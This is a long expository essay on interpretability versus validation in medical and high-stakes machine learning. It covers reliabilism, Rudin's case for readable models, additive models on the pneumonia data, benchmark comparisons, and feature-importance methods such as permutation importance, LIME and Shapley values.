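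This is a good answer to anyone who thinks validation just means a high test score. But the example is unusually easy, because critics could dismiss the classifier knowing only that its inputs were faces. Checking the inputs would not have exposed the problem with the pneumonia net, since asthma is a sensible input and only the association was alarming. Experts sometimes need to know what association a model has inferred before they can check it against medical knowledge, and computational reliabilism was supposed to make knowing this unnecessary.

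Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether computational reliabilism requires transparency. In the abstract they say it does not, but later in the paper they list transparency among the signs of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary though not sufficient.

They also argue that post hoc explanations only move the problem, because users then need a reason to believe the program that explains the black box, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts such explanations without testing them, but it doesn't apply to a readable model, which needs no second program. And a reliabilist ought to accept an explanation program that tests have shown to be right most of the time, for the same reason that she accepts dose-AI.

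Durán and Jongsma claim only that reliability justifies belief, not that it settles what doctors should do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both can accept the prediction. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms, because justifying a belief is not the same as justifying an action. Smart, James and colleagues, in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, likewise distinguish moral from epistemic justification and argue that reliability does not provide the moral kind.

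*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of people and AI systems, and counts stress-testing, auditing and public debate among the signs of reliability. On this account, reliability gives users reasons to act on an output, but further evidence can defeat those reasons. That seems right, but someone who cannot follow the model's reasoning has fewer ways to find such evidence.

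### Three problems that may not need interpretability

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. In her view, people who describe the difficulty as a "black box problem" have already assumed one possible solution, making the model interpretable, and tend to overlook the others.

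She also doubts that the concept of interpretability is clear enough to be useful. Explaining what caused an output is not the same as giving a reason to accept it. In a passage quoted in Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also called *Against Interpretability*, she compares a causal account of a neural network to a person's description of how their neurons are firing when asked why they gave an answer.

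Krishnan then takes up three problems that people hope interpretability will solve. On justification, she gives the reliabilist answer that Durán and Jongsma would develop a year later. On discrimination, Buijsman reports that she argues auditors can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and developers can correct it without an explainable model. Comparing outcomes often gives better evidence of bias than the model's weights, which suppressors can make misleading. But auditors can compare only groups that someone has recorded and thought to compare.

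The remaining problem is what to do when a model's judgement conflicts with a person's. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a specialist who recommends one treatment while a neural network recommends another. The doctor could ask a human colleague for reasons, but she can't question the network. A reliabilist would tell her to defer to whichever is more reliable.

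In simple cases she can calculate how far to defer. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the doctor is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the model is

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

She should side with the model, but with much less confidence than its 90% accuracy suggests, and she can work this out without an explanation of its prediction.

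The doctor does need figures for the right group of patients. Hatherley objects that reliability can be compared across the whole population, the local community, a protected group, or people with a particular disease. These comparisons may give different answers, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one. If the model is right only 60% of the time for patients like the one in front of her, and she is still right 80% of the time, the chance that the model is right when they disagree drops to 27%, and she should trust herself. Validation can show how accurate the model is for similar patients if someone has tested it on enough of them. But she also has to know which similarities matter, and that depends partly on what the model relies on.

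Krishnan says that her paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and most of her argument is compatible with using it wherever it is the best tool.

### The drawbacks of requiring explanations

Lawmakers had meanwhile begun moving towards requiring explanations of black-box decisions. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, argue that such a requirement would be a mistake in medicine. They mainly object to post hoc explanation by a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. They point out that the imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect imitation would be no different from the black box.

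Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, say that doctors who receive approximate explanations of a black-box model gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how it works. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. An investigator who relies on an approximate explanation after something goes wrong may end up further from the cause, especially if the system has several components, each with its own partial explanation. And if regulators approved only models that a simple explanation can imitate well, developers might have to give up accuracy on complex inputs such as images and gene sequences. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar verdict later that year in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*.

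Babic and colleagues would rather regulators ask how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, and require well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They compare medical AI with prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they reasonably trust it because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and other experts continue to scrutinise it.

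Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which they think would build trust. This is sensible, but it is also a basic way to find out which inputs a model relies on and whether each one raises or lowers the output. It could have shown what the pneumonia net had learned about asthma. Babic and colleagues object much more to a particular kind of explanation than to people learning how a model behaves.

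In response to this criticism, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post hoc explanations are no "silver bullet", but argues that they are useful even if they only approximate the model's reasoning, for example by helping doctors predict how it will behave. Hatherley was more pessimistic a year earlier, when he, Sparrow and Howard wrote that such methods could not yet overcome the problem of opacity. The two positions are compatible, since an imperfect explanation may still help. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. DHInsights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* experiment on diagnosing skin lesions in which explanations sometimes seemed to do more harm than good.

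Even if explanations are useful in some cases, that would not justify requiring them by law. A regulator who requires an explanation for every device will receive one even when the available methods produce misleading explanations. Babic and colleagues have the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether the law should require explanations.

### Whether validation can cover the cases that arise

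The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt well-validated systems from the need for explanation, and London would forbid using a model for any decision on which nobody has validated it. They could agree about almost any particular system if they agreed on how well past tests represent the cases it will be used on. Grote comes close to this view in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens a model's ability to generalise or the quality of the decisions that clinicians make with it.

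Some tasks suit validation very well. Babic and colleagues mention a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms. Developers can collect many recordings and have cardiologists label them, and the right label doesn't depend on what the doctor does next. Pneumonia triage is much harder to validate, because no one can observe how the patients sent to hospital would have done at home.

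Even a good trial can miss harm to a rare group. Suppose 2,000 patients take part, half of them treated with the model's advice, and 5% have a condition the model handles badly. Each half then contains about 50 such patients. If the model's advice raises their risk of death from 2% to 8%, about four of the 50 would be expected to die instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This adds only three deaths among the 1,000 patients treated with the model's advice, and better outcomes for the other patients could hide them. A researcher who already suspected the problem could enrol more patients with the condition. Examining how the model works is one way to form that suspicion, though medical knowledge or a review of individual errors might also be enough.

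Conditions also change after the trial, and Hatherley gives several examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different diseases with them. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to ask for a test. Developers can retrain the model on new data, but the hospital is then using a version that nobody has tested. Even small updates can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so a doctor might enter the same symptoms before and after an update and receive different diagnoses. Two hospitals that update their copies separately may also end up with models that give different diagnoses for the same symptoms.

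London's continuing audits are meant for this situation, and they would catch a general decline in accuracy if outcomes arrived quickly enough. They would be slower to catch a change that affected few patients. Hatherley doesn't think current explanation methods would do much better, because they are largely unsuited to showing how an update has changed a model's reasoning. The limits of validation therefore support the case for interpretability only if there is evidence that it can find the failures that testing misses.

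A more practical difficulty is that thorough validation often doesn't happen. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI-based medical devices had reached the American market through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. London's argument may not apply to such a device, because it depends on thorough validation.

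Babic and colleagues also accept that some decisions need more than validation. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they think the hospital owes patients clear rules fixed in advance. In such cases they recommend using a readable model from the outset, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

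## The case for models that people can read

Babic and colleagues recommend readable models only for certain decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) goes much further. She wants developers to use readable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

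Rudin suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Both proposals matter most if readable models often match black boxes. She thinks they do for structured data, that is, tables whose columns are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of past arrests. After years of work on health care, criminal justice, credit and power grids, she had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

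### When the explanation is a second model

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate, simpler model that imitates the black box. She argues, as Babic and colleagues later did, that the imitation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it usually can't tell whether their case is one of those.

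The argument works against models that imitate a black box, but people can also say true things about a black box without imitating it. For example, Babic and colleagues suggest changing one input and watching the output, which gives an incomplete but accurate picture. Rudin objects that such explanations may leave out too much to be useful, which will be true of some methods but not others.

Her practical complaint is harder to avoid. Someone who relies on a black box and an explainer has two models to troubleshoot. If an explainer had wrongly shown that the pneumonia net predicted a higher risk of death for patients with asthma, the doctors would have felt reassured about what they needed to worry about.

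### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates whether a person will be arrested again after release, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, age and criminal history. Because race received some weight even with the other two factors included, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

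A small example with invented numbers shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a secret score depends only on age. It is 8 points for people aged 20, and 4 points for people aged 30 or 40. Group A contains people aged 20 and 40, and everyone in group B is 30. A linear model that subtracts 0.2 points for each year of age, and another 2 points for belonging to group B, reproduces every score perfectly. It includes group membership, which has no effect on the real score, only because a straight line can't fit the way the score drops with age and then levels off.

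Rudin thinks something similar may have happened with COMPAS, which seems to be nonlinear. Because the formula is secret, she says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Even if she is right, the score's results could differ between Black and white defendants because of those correlations.

COMPAS is an odd example to use against complex models. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it without a machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The example therefore supports disclosure at least as much as it supports using a different kind of model.

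Her comparison of COMPAS with a very short rule list is more useful. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of these wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

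A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The developer chooses λ. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without testing each one. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

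Being readable doesn't make the list fair. It predicts that an 18-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested and that an 18-year-old woman with the same record won't. But anyone who reads the list can see this and object. A judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

### Additive models and the pneumonia data

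Three rules are too crude for many medical problems. A generalised additive model is more flexible, but still lets people look at one input at a time. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here y is the outcome, and E[y] is its expected value given the inputs. If y is 1 for patients who die and 0 for those who live, E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g then usually turns p into log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The constant b₀ sets the baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data that gives the points to add or subtract for each value of input xⱼ. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

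Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, which is −2.2 in log odds. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built this way, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log odds. If everything else about the patient is average, the total rises to at least −1.2, a risk of about 23%.

The effect of one input can depend on another. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients. An additive model can include a term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for such a pair, which people can view as a coloured map with one input on each axis. Caruana and colleagues first fitted the single curves, then searched for pairs that explained what the curves did not explain. They kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 inputs.

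They trained and tested the model on the same split of 14,199 patients as the 1997 evaluation. They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The AUCs were as follows.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
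| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many small models into one that is hard to read, and neither beat the additive model with pairs by a meaningful amount. The table omits the neural net of the 1990s, but its reported lead over logistic regression on the pneumonia data was about 0.02, which would put it level with the additive model or slightly ahead. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. Its AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the coarse age bands and other categories that doctors had drawn up for logistic regression.

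Asthma had its own graph in this model, so people could see that it appeared to protect patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and Caruana and colleagues recommended investigating those two terms before changing them. The graph for heart rate showed a gap in the data that a test score would not have revealed. There were no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as 0.

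Anyone who wants to correct the asthma term can delete it or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues adjust each term to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the model's baseline. But either edit can introduce errors. With the term deleted, the model treats asthma as irrelevant, although the doctors believed it was dangerous. Redrawing the graph requires a number that can't be estimated from the data, because so many of the asthma patients had received intensive care. The model's terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease may also carry part of the same pattern, and the model learned them with the asthma term in place.

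Held-out accuracy can't show whether the edit is correct. Because the asthma patients in the test set had also received aggressive care, raising their predicted risk would probably lower the AUC even if the new value were right for a patient sent home. The AUCs in the table are for the model before any such edit. A hospital that edits a model by hand therefore needs separate medical evidence for the new value, and it should validate the edited model as carefully as it would a new one.

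### Why an accurate simple model may exist

To explain why such restricted models do so well, Rudin starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the observation into a definition. Take a class of models F, and let L(f) be the average error of model f on the training data. If f* is the model with the lowest error, the Rashomon set is

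{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

where θ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 12% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 13% of the time.

Now suppose that simple models are scattered throughout a class of complex ones, so that every good complex model is close to a simple one, meaning that the two give nearly the same predictions. If small changes in predictions cause only small changes in error, the simple model will be nearly as accurate. A Rashomon set with room for many separate neighbourhoods must then contain many simple models, at least one in each neighbourhood.

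Semenova and colleagues illustrate the effect of the share of good models with a class of 100,000 models, from which they draw the "simple" ones at random. If 1% of the class is good, 526 simple models are enough to give a 99% chance that the best of them performs close to the best model in the class. If only 0.1% is good, it takes 5,156. They acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample in practice.

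The proof also assumes that the simple models are spread widely enough, which is much of what a sceptic would question. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and offer a rough test instead. If several very different algorithms score about the same on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a readable model is worth searching for.

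Noise makes this more likely. Two pneumonia patients with identical records may fare differently, and no model can predict the difference from those records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that complex models do worse on new cases when outcomes are noisy, which leads analysts to use simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models are good. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, contrasts this with recognising objects in pictures, where there is hardly any noise because whether a given picture contains a chair doesn't vary.

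When a Rashomon set is large, its models can disagree about individual people and rely on different inputs, even if they are equally accurate overall. Rudin regards this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. Applicants might disagree if the chosen model rejects them and an equally accurate one would have accepted them. Reading the chosen model also does not show how the world works, since another model with the same accuracy may suggest a different explanation.

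### What readability costs in accuracy

The theory implies only that accurate readable models may exist. Whether developers can find them is an empirical question, and Rudin's experience is encouraging. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead. She reports that it performed no worse than the black boxes, and it won a prize.

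She also worked on predicting electrical failures across New York City, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. An ordinary benchmark can't measure this benefit because every model is tested on the same data, with no corrections allowed.

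Benchmarks are still the best protection against being misled by a few well-chosen examples. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena* by reviewing 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and keeping the 51 that met their standards for realistic prediction from tables. They compared 16 kinds of model using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. A model rated 400 points higher than another is expected to win about 91% of the time.

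One of the 16 was the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, an additive model of the kind Caruana helped develop. On one of the leaderboards, EBM scored 1202 at its default settings. LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular black boxes that add together many decision trees, scored 1206 and 1229. At those scores, XGBoost should beat EBM on only about 54% of datasets, and the margins of error overlap.

Erickson and colleagues also tried 200 other settings for most models and combined the best results into an ensemble. This raised EBM's score to 1292, but the leading models, including LightGBM and two neural networks, scored higher. One of those networks, TabM, had already scored 1348 at its default settings. An ensemble of additive models is also harder to read than a single one, unless someone merges the curves.

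Linear models did much worse, reaching only 919 even after tuning. Default LightGBM would beat them about 84% of the time. So choosing a readable model does mean losing accuracy if the only readable models available are linear. Rudin similarly suggested in 2025 that Breiman had seen a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he was thinking of linear models and the crude decision trees of the 1980s. The benchmark didn't include the short rule lists and optimised trees that she prefers, so it doesn't show how they would compare.

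Elo ratings also count a narrow win the same as a wide one, so they can't show whether a hospital that chose EBM would lose a negligible amount of accuracy or enough to matter.

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, are a more serious challenge. They are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, and they can predict the missing outcomes in a new dataset without further training. Erickson and colleagues, two of whom had helped build the foundation model TabPFNv2, report that it beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it. Many medical datasets are of this size.

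The result is hard to reconcile with Rudin's claim, published a month later, that complex neural networks have made no progress on noisy problems "because they can't". The small datasets included noisy ones, such as credit risk and customers leaving a bank. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but TabPFNv2 did best on small tables. The 2025 ratings may already understate the gap, since *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists newer foundation models, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, on the same benchmark.

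Foundation models could also help readable models catch up in accuracy. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using foundation models to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should include. The additive model would make the predictions, so people could still read it.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 models. For 40 datasets, they also held out a connected region of cases for testing, so that the models had to predict for combinations of inputs absent from the training data. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM did. An ordinary held-out score does not measure accuracy on such cases, so it may overstate what a hospital or bank would gain by choosing the black box.

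The result has limits. Dimitriadis and colleagues kept the relation between inputs and outcome the same in the removed region, so their test doesn't cover changes in that relation, such as those that sending asthma patients home would cause. Their model also includes every possible pair of inputs, so with the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data it would have 1,035 pair terms to inspect, compared with ten in the model Caruana and colleagues used.

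The benchmarks suggest that a good additive model often gives up little or no accuracy against a black box at default settings, and somewhat more against the best black box available. The difference could sometimes matter a great deal. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends readable models in medicine, gives a hypothetical example in which a readable model detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests from five measurements and a black box detects 85% from hundreds. The black box would catch 100 more of every 1,000 arrests. The paper replies in part that such gaps often arise because developers haven't worked hard enough on the readable model. That may be so, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two today. Rudin's stricter rule wouldn't forbid the black box here, because it applies only when the readable model performs equally well.

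### Images, text and raw signals

The claim that readable models match black boxes is weakest when the inputs have no meaning on their own. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for the brightness of each pixel, but a single pixel gives almost no evidence of whether the picture shows a dog, and the dog may be anywhere in the frame. The same is true of single readings in a sound recording. Predictions in these cases depend on combinations of many inputs, and additive models leave out all but the simplest combinations. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the broader objection that many interesting real-world problems are beyond models that are readable from the start.

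Rudin responds by building some readability into the network. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head to a typical clay-coloured sparrow's head and the throat to a typical sparrow's throat, then add up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

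The classifier uses these comparisons to calculate its prediction, so they are faithful to the calculation, while an imitation of the model may not be. But a deep network still computes the similarities. A person can see that the classifier scores two heads as similar without knowing whether the score depends on the shape of the beak or the lighting, so they learn less than a doctor can from the asthma graph.

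### Readable models that are too large to read

Even with tabular data, a usually readable type of model can be too large for anyone to follow. Lipton pointed this out about very deep decision trees and linear models with thousands of weights. Rudin agrees that size matters, citing research suggesting that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. In 2025 she described simple models as ones that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. A doctor could look through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model but couldn't work out a prediction in her head.

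Short models can also be less clear than they look. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons people read off decision trees and rule lists often include conditions that made no difference. For example, the Broward County list predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old man with one prior offence. The first rule doesn't apply to him because of his age, the second because of his age and record, and the third because of his record. But knowing that he is over 23 and has no more than three prior offences is enough to determine the prediction. His sex is irrelevant, although the list mentions it. The paper concludes that readable models need explanations too, but shows that a computer can quickly find exact ones for trees and rule lists. These explanations are always correct for the model, so Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply to them.

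The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients they showed only the six that added most to the predicted risk. One patient's risk was high mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. This explains a single prediction well, but a harmful pattern like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the thousands of other terms. For such large models, Caruana and colleagues suggest ranking the terms by importance, for example by how far the AUC drops when each is removed, though they say that no single measure of importance is best.

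## Finding which inputs a trained model relies on

People can also rank inputs by importance when a model has no readable terms, so a developer can train whatever model predicts best and work out afterwards which inputs it uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that this is often better than restricting developers to readable models. They doubt that any set of rules short enough to read could judge the sentiment of a sentence accurately. Separate explanations can also be adjusted to how much detail the reader wants. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case where people found 41 rules overwhelming and another where a user patiently analysed 29,050. A company that replaces its model can keep giving its staff the same kind of explanation.

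Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a black box may be unacceptable where an exact explanation is a legal or ethical requirement, and that a readable model may be preferable if it is just as accurate. Rudin would agree with both points. But she objects that a second model can be wrong about the first, so Ribeiro and colleagues need to show that their explanations are faithful.

It is easiest to judge which inputs a model relies on when the right answer is known. Suppose a hospital's records have two columns, x₁ and x₂, that hold the same blood test under different names. Both are +1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half, and the outcome y always equals x₁. Model A predicts x₁, model B predicts x₂, and model C predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2. All three are right every time, so no held-out score can distinguish them. But if the laboratory started entering random values in x₁, A would fail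 while B would still predict correctly.

### Scrambling an input or taking it away

Leo Breiman proposed a simple way to measure this kind of reliance in 2001. Shuffle one column among the patients, leave everything else alone, and see how much worse the predictions get. If L is the error on one case and xᵢ′ is case i with input j shuffled, the permutation importance of j is

(1/N) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

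Shuffling x₁ gives about half the patients the wrong value. For those patients, A is off by 2, a squared error of 4, so its mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. C is off by 1 for the same patients, so its mean squared error rises to 0.5, while B's stays at 0.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the new error by the old one instead of subtracting. Division is impossible here because the old error is zero. They also argue that one model's score is little guide to the prediction problem, and propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input across the whole Rashomon set. In the example, every model of the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ is perfect, and shuffling x₁ raises its error by 2w². If w must lie between 0 and 1, the increase ranges from 0 to 2. But 3x₁ − 2x₂ is also perfect, and its error would rise by 18, so the range depends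 heavily on which models the analyst allows.

Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, whose formula they could not inspect. They studied flexible models that predicted COMPAS scores fairly well from the Broward County records, and concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the score. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does.

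Shuffling also creates patients who cannot exist, with +1 in one column and −1 in the other. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. A model has no training data for such cases, so its predictions for them can be extreme. For example, a model D could predict x₁ when the two columns agree and 10 when they differ. It would be correct for every real patient, yet shuffling either column would raise its error by 50.5.

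Hooker and Mentch showed that this happens with ordinary models. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five of the inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs with a weight of 1, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked the inputs correctly.

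One fix is to shuffle only in ways that keep the data realistic. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predict each input from the others and shuffle only the part that the others fail to predict. They also rescale the inputs so that the new values stay within the original range. In a test on a regression model of Boston house prices, ordinary shuffling of a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, although guessing the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84. With their restricted shuffling, the increase was 0.72. The problem was much smaller in a random forest trained on the same houses.

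Restricting the shuffling, however, turns the score into a measure of the information that an input adds to the others. Shuffling x₁ only among patients with the same x₂ leaves every value unchanged, so x₁ scores zero even in model A, which uses no other input. In Borgonovo and colleagues' version of the ten-input simulation, the correct restricted score for the first input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with the second rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula stays at 1.

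One alternative Hooker and Mentch recommend is to remove input j and retrain the model. The importance of j is then the error of the model trained without j minus the error of the original. The new model never has to predict for an impossible patient. But in the example, x₁ and x₂ both score zero because either column can replace the other. The error rises to 1 only when both are removed. Retraining is a good way to decide whether a hospital can stop paying for a test, but a poor way to find out what the model already in use relies on, since it compares that model with a different one.

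### Explaining a single prediction

These scores describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, call this global interpretability and note that most work on neural networks has been local, explaining particular predictions. The two can differ greatly. For example, pregnancy might hardly affect a model's accuracy across all patients but still decide its prediction for one of them. Local methods usually give each input a number, called its attribution.

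For a neural network, the attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output changes as input j changes slightly. It is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in model A, the reverse in B, and 0.5 for each in C. For an image classifier, researchers display the gradient for each pixel in a heat map called a saliency map.

Gradients can miss an input that matters. Suppose a model follows a steep S-shaped curve, staying near −1 while x₁ is clearly negative and near +1 once it is clearly positive. Switching x₁ from +1 to −1 reverses the prediction, but at x₁ = 1 the curve is flat and the gradient is almost zero. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x̄, such as an all-black picture, to the actual input:

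(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα.

With a baseline of zero, the line crosses the steep part of the curve and x₁ gets an attribution of about 1. The attribution now depends on the baseline, and there is often no obvious choice.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only the model's predictions. To explain how a model classified a piece of text, it deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a simple model g to the results. Altered texts that stay close to the original count for more. LIME looks for the g that minimises

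Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the black box's prediction for altered text z, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a linear model limited to a few words, and its weights are the explanation. For model A, varying the two columns separately would give weights of about 1 and 0.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. This one example doesn't show how often LIME would find such a problem.

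Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image regions can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. A linear g may also fit the model badly, even close to the original case. When they used LIME to explain why a neural network classified "This is not bad" as positive, it gave both "not" and "bad" positive weights, although only the combination is positive. Users can at least check how closely g matches the black box on the altered texts.

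### Shapley values and the missing inputs

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's software package SHAP made them a popular way to explain predictions. The inputs are the players, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. Reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much each one changes the expected prediction, and average over every possible order:

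φⱼ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and S contains the inputs revealed before j.

Defining v is difficult because a model can't make a prediction with an input missing. Whoever computes v has to fill in plausible values for the missing input and average the resulting predictions. For model A and a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the average prediction is 0 when neither input is known and 1 when x₁ alone or both inputs are known. When only x₂ is known, there are two defensible answers.

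One answer is to draw x₁ from all patients, regardless of x₂. This breaks the link between the columns, and the average prediction stays at 0. Revealing x₂ then never changes the average prediction, so the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The other answer is to draw x₁ only from patients with x₂ = 1. This keeps the link and gives an average prediction of 1. Whichever input is revealed first now gets all the credit, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.5.

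| Importance of x₁ | A = x₁ | B = x₂ | C = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling x₁ | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shuffling x₁ among patients with equal x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining without x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
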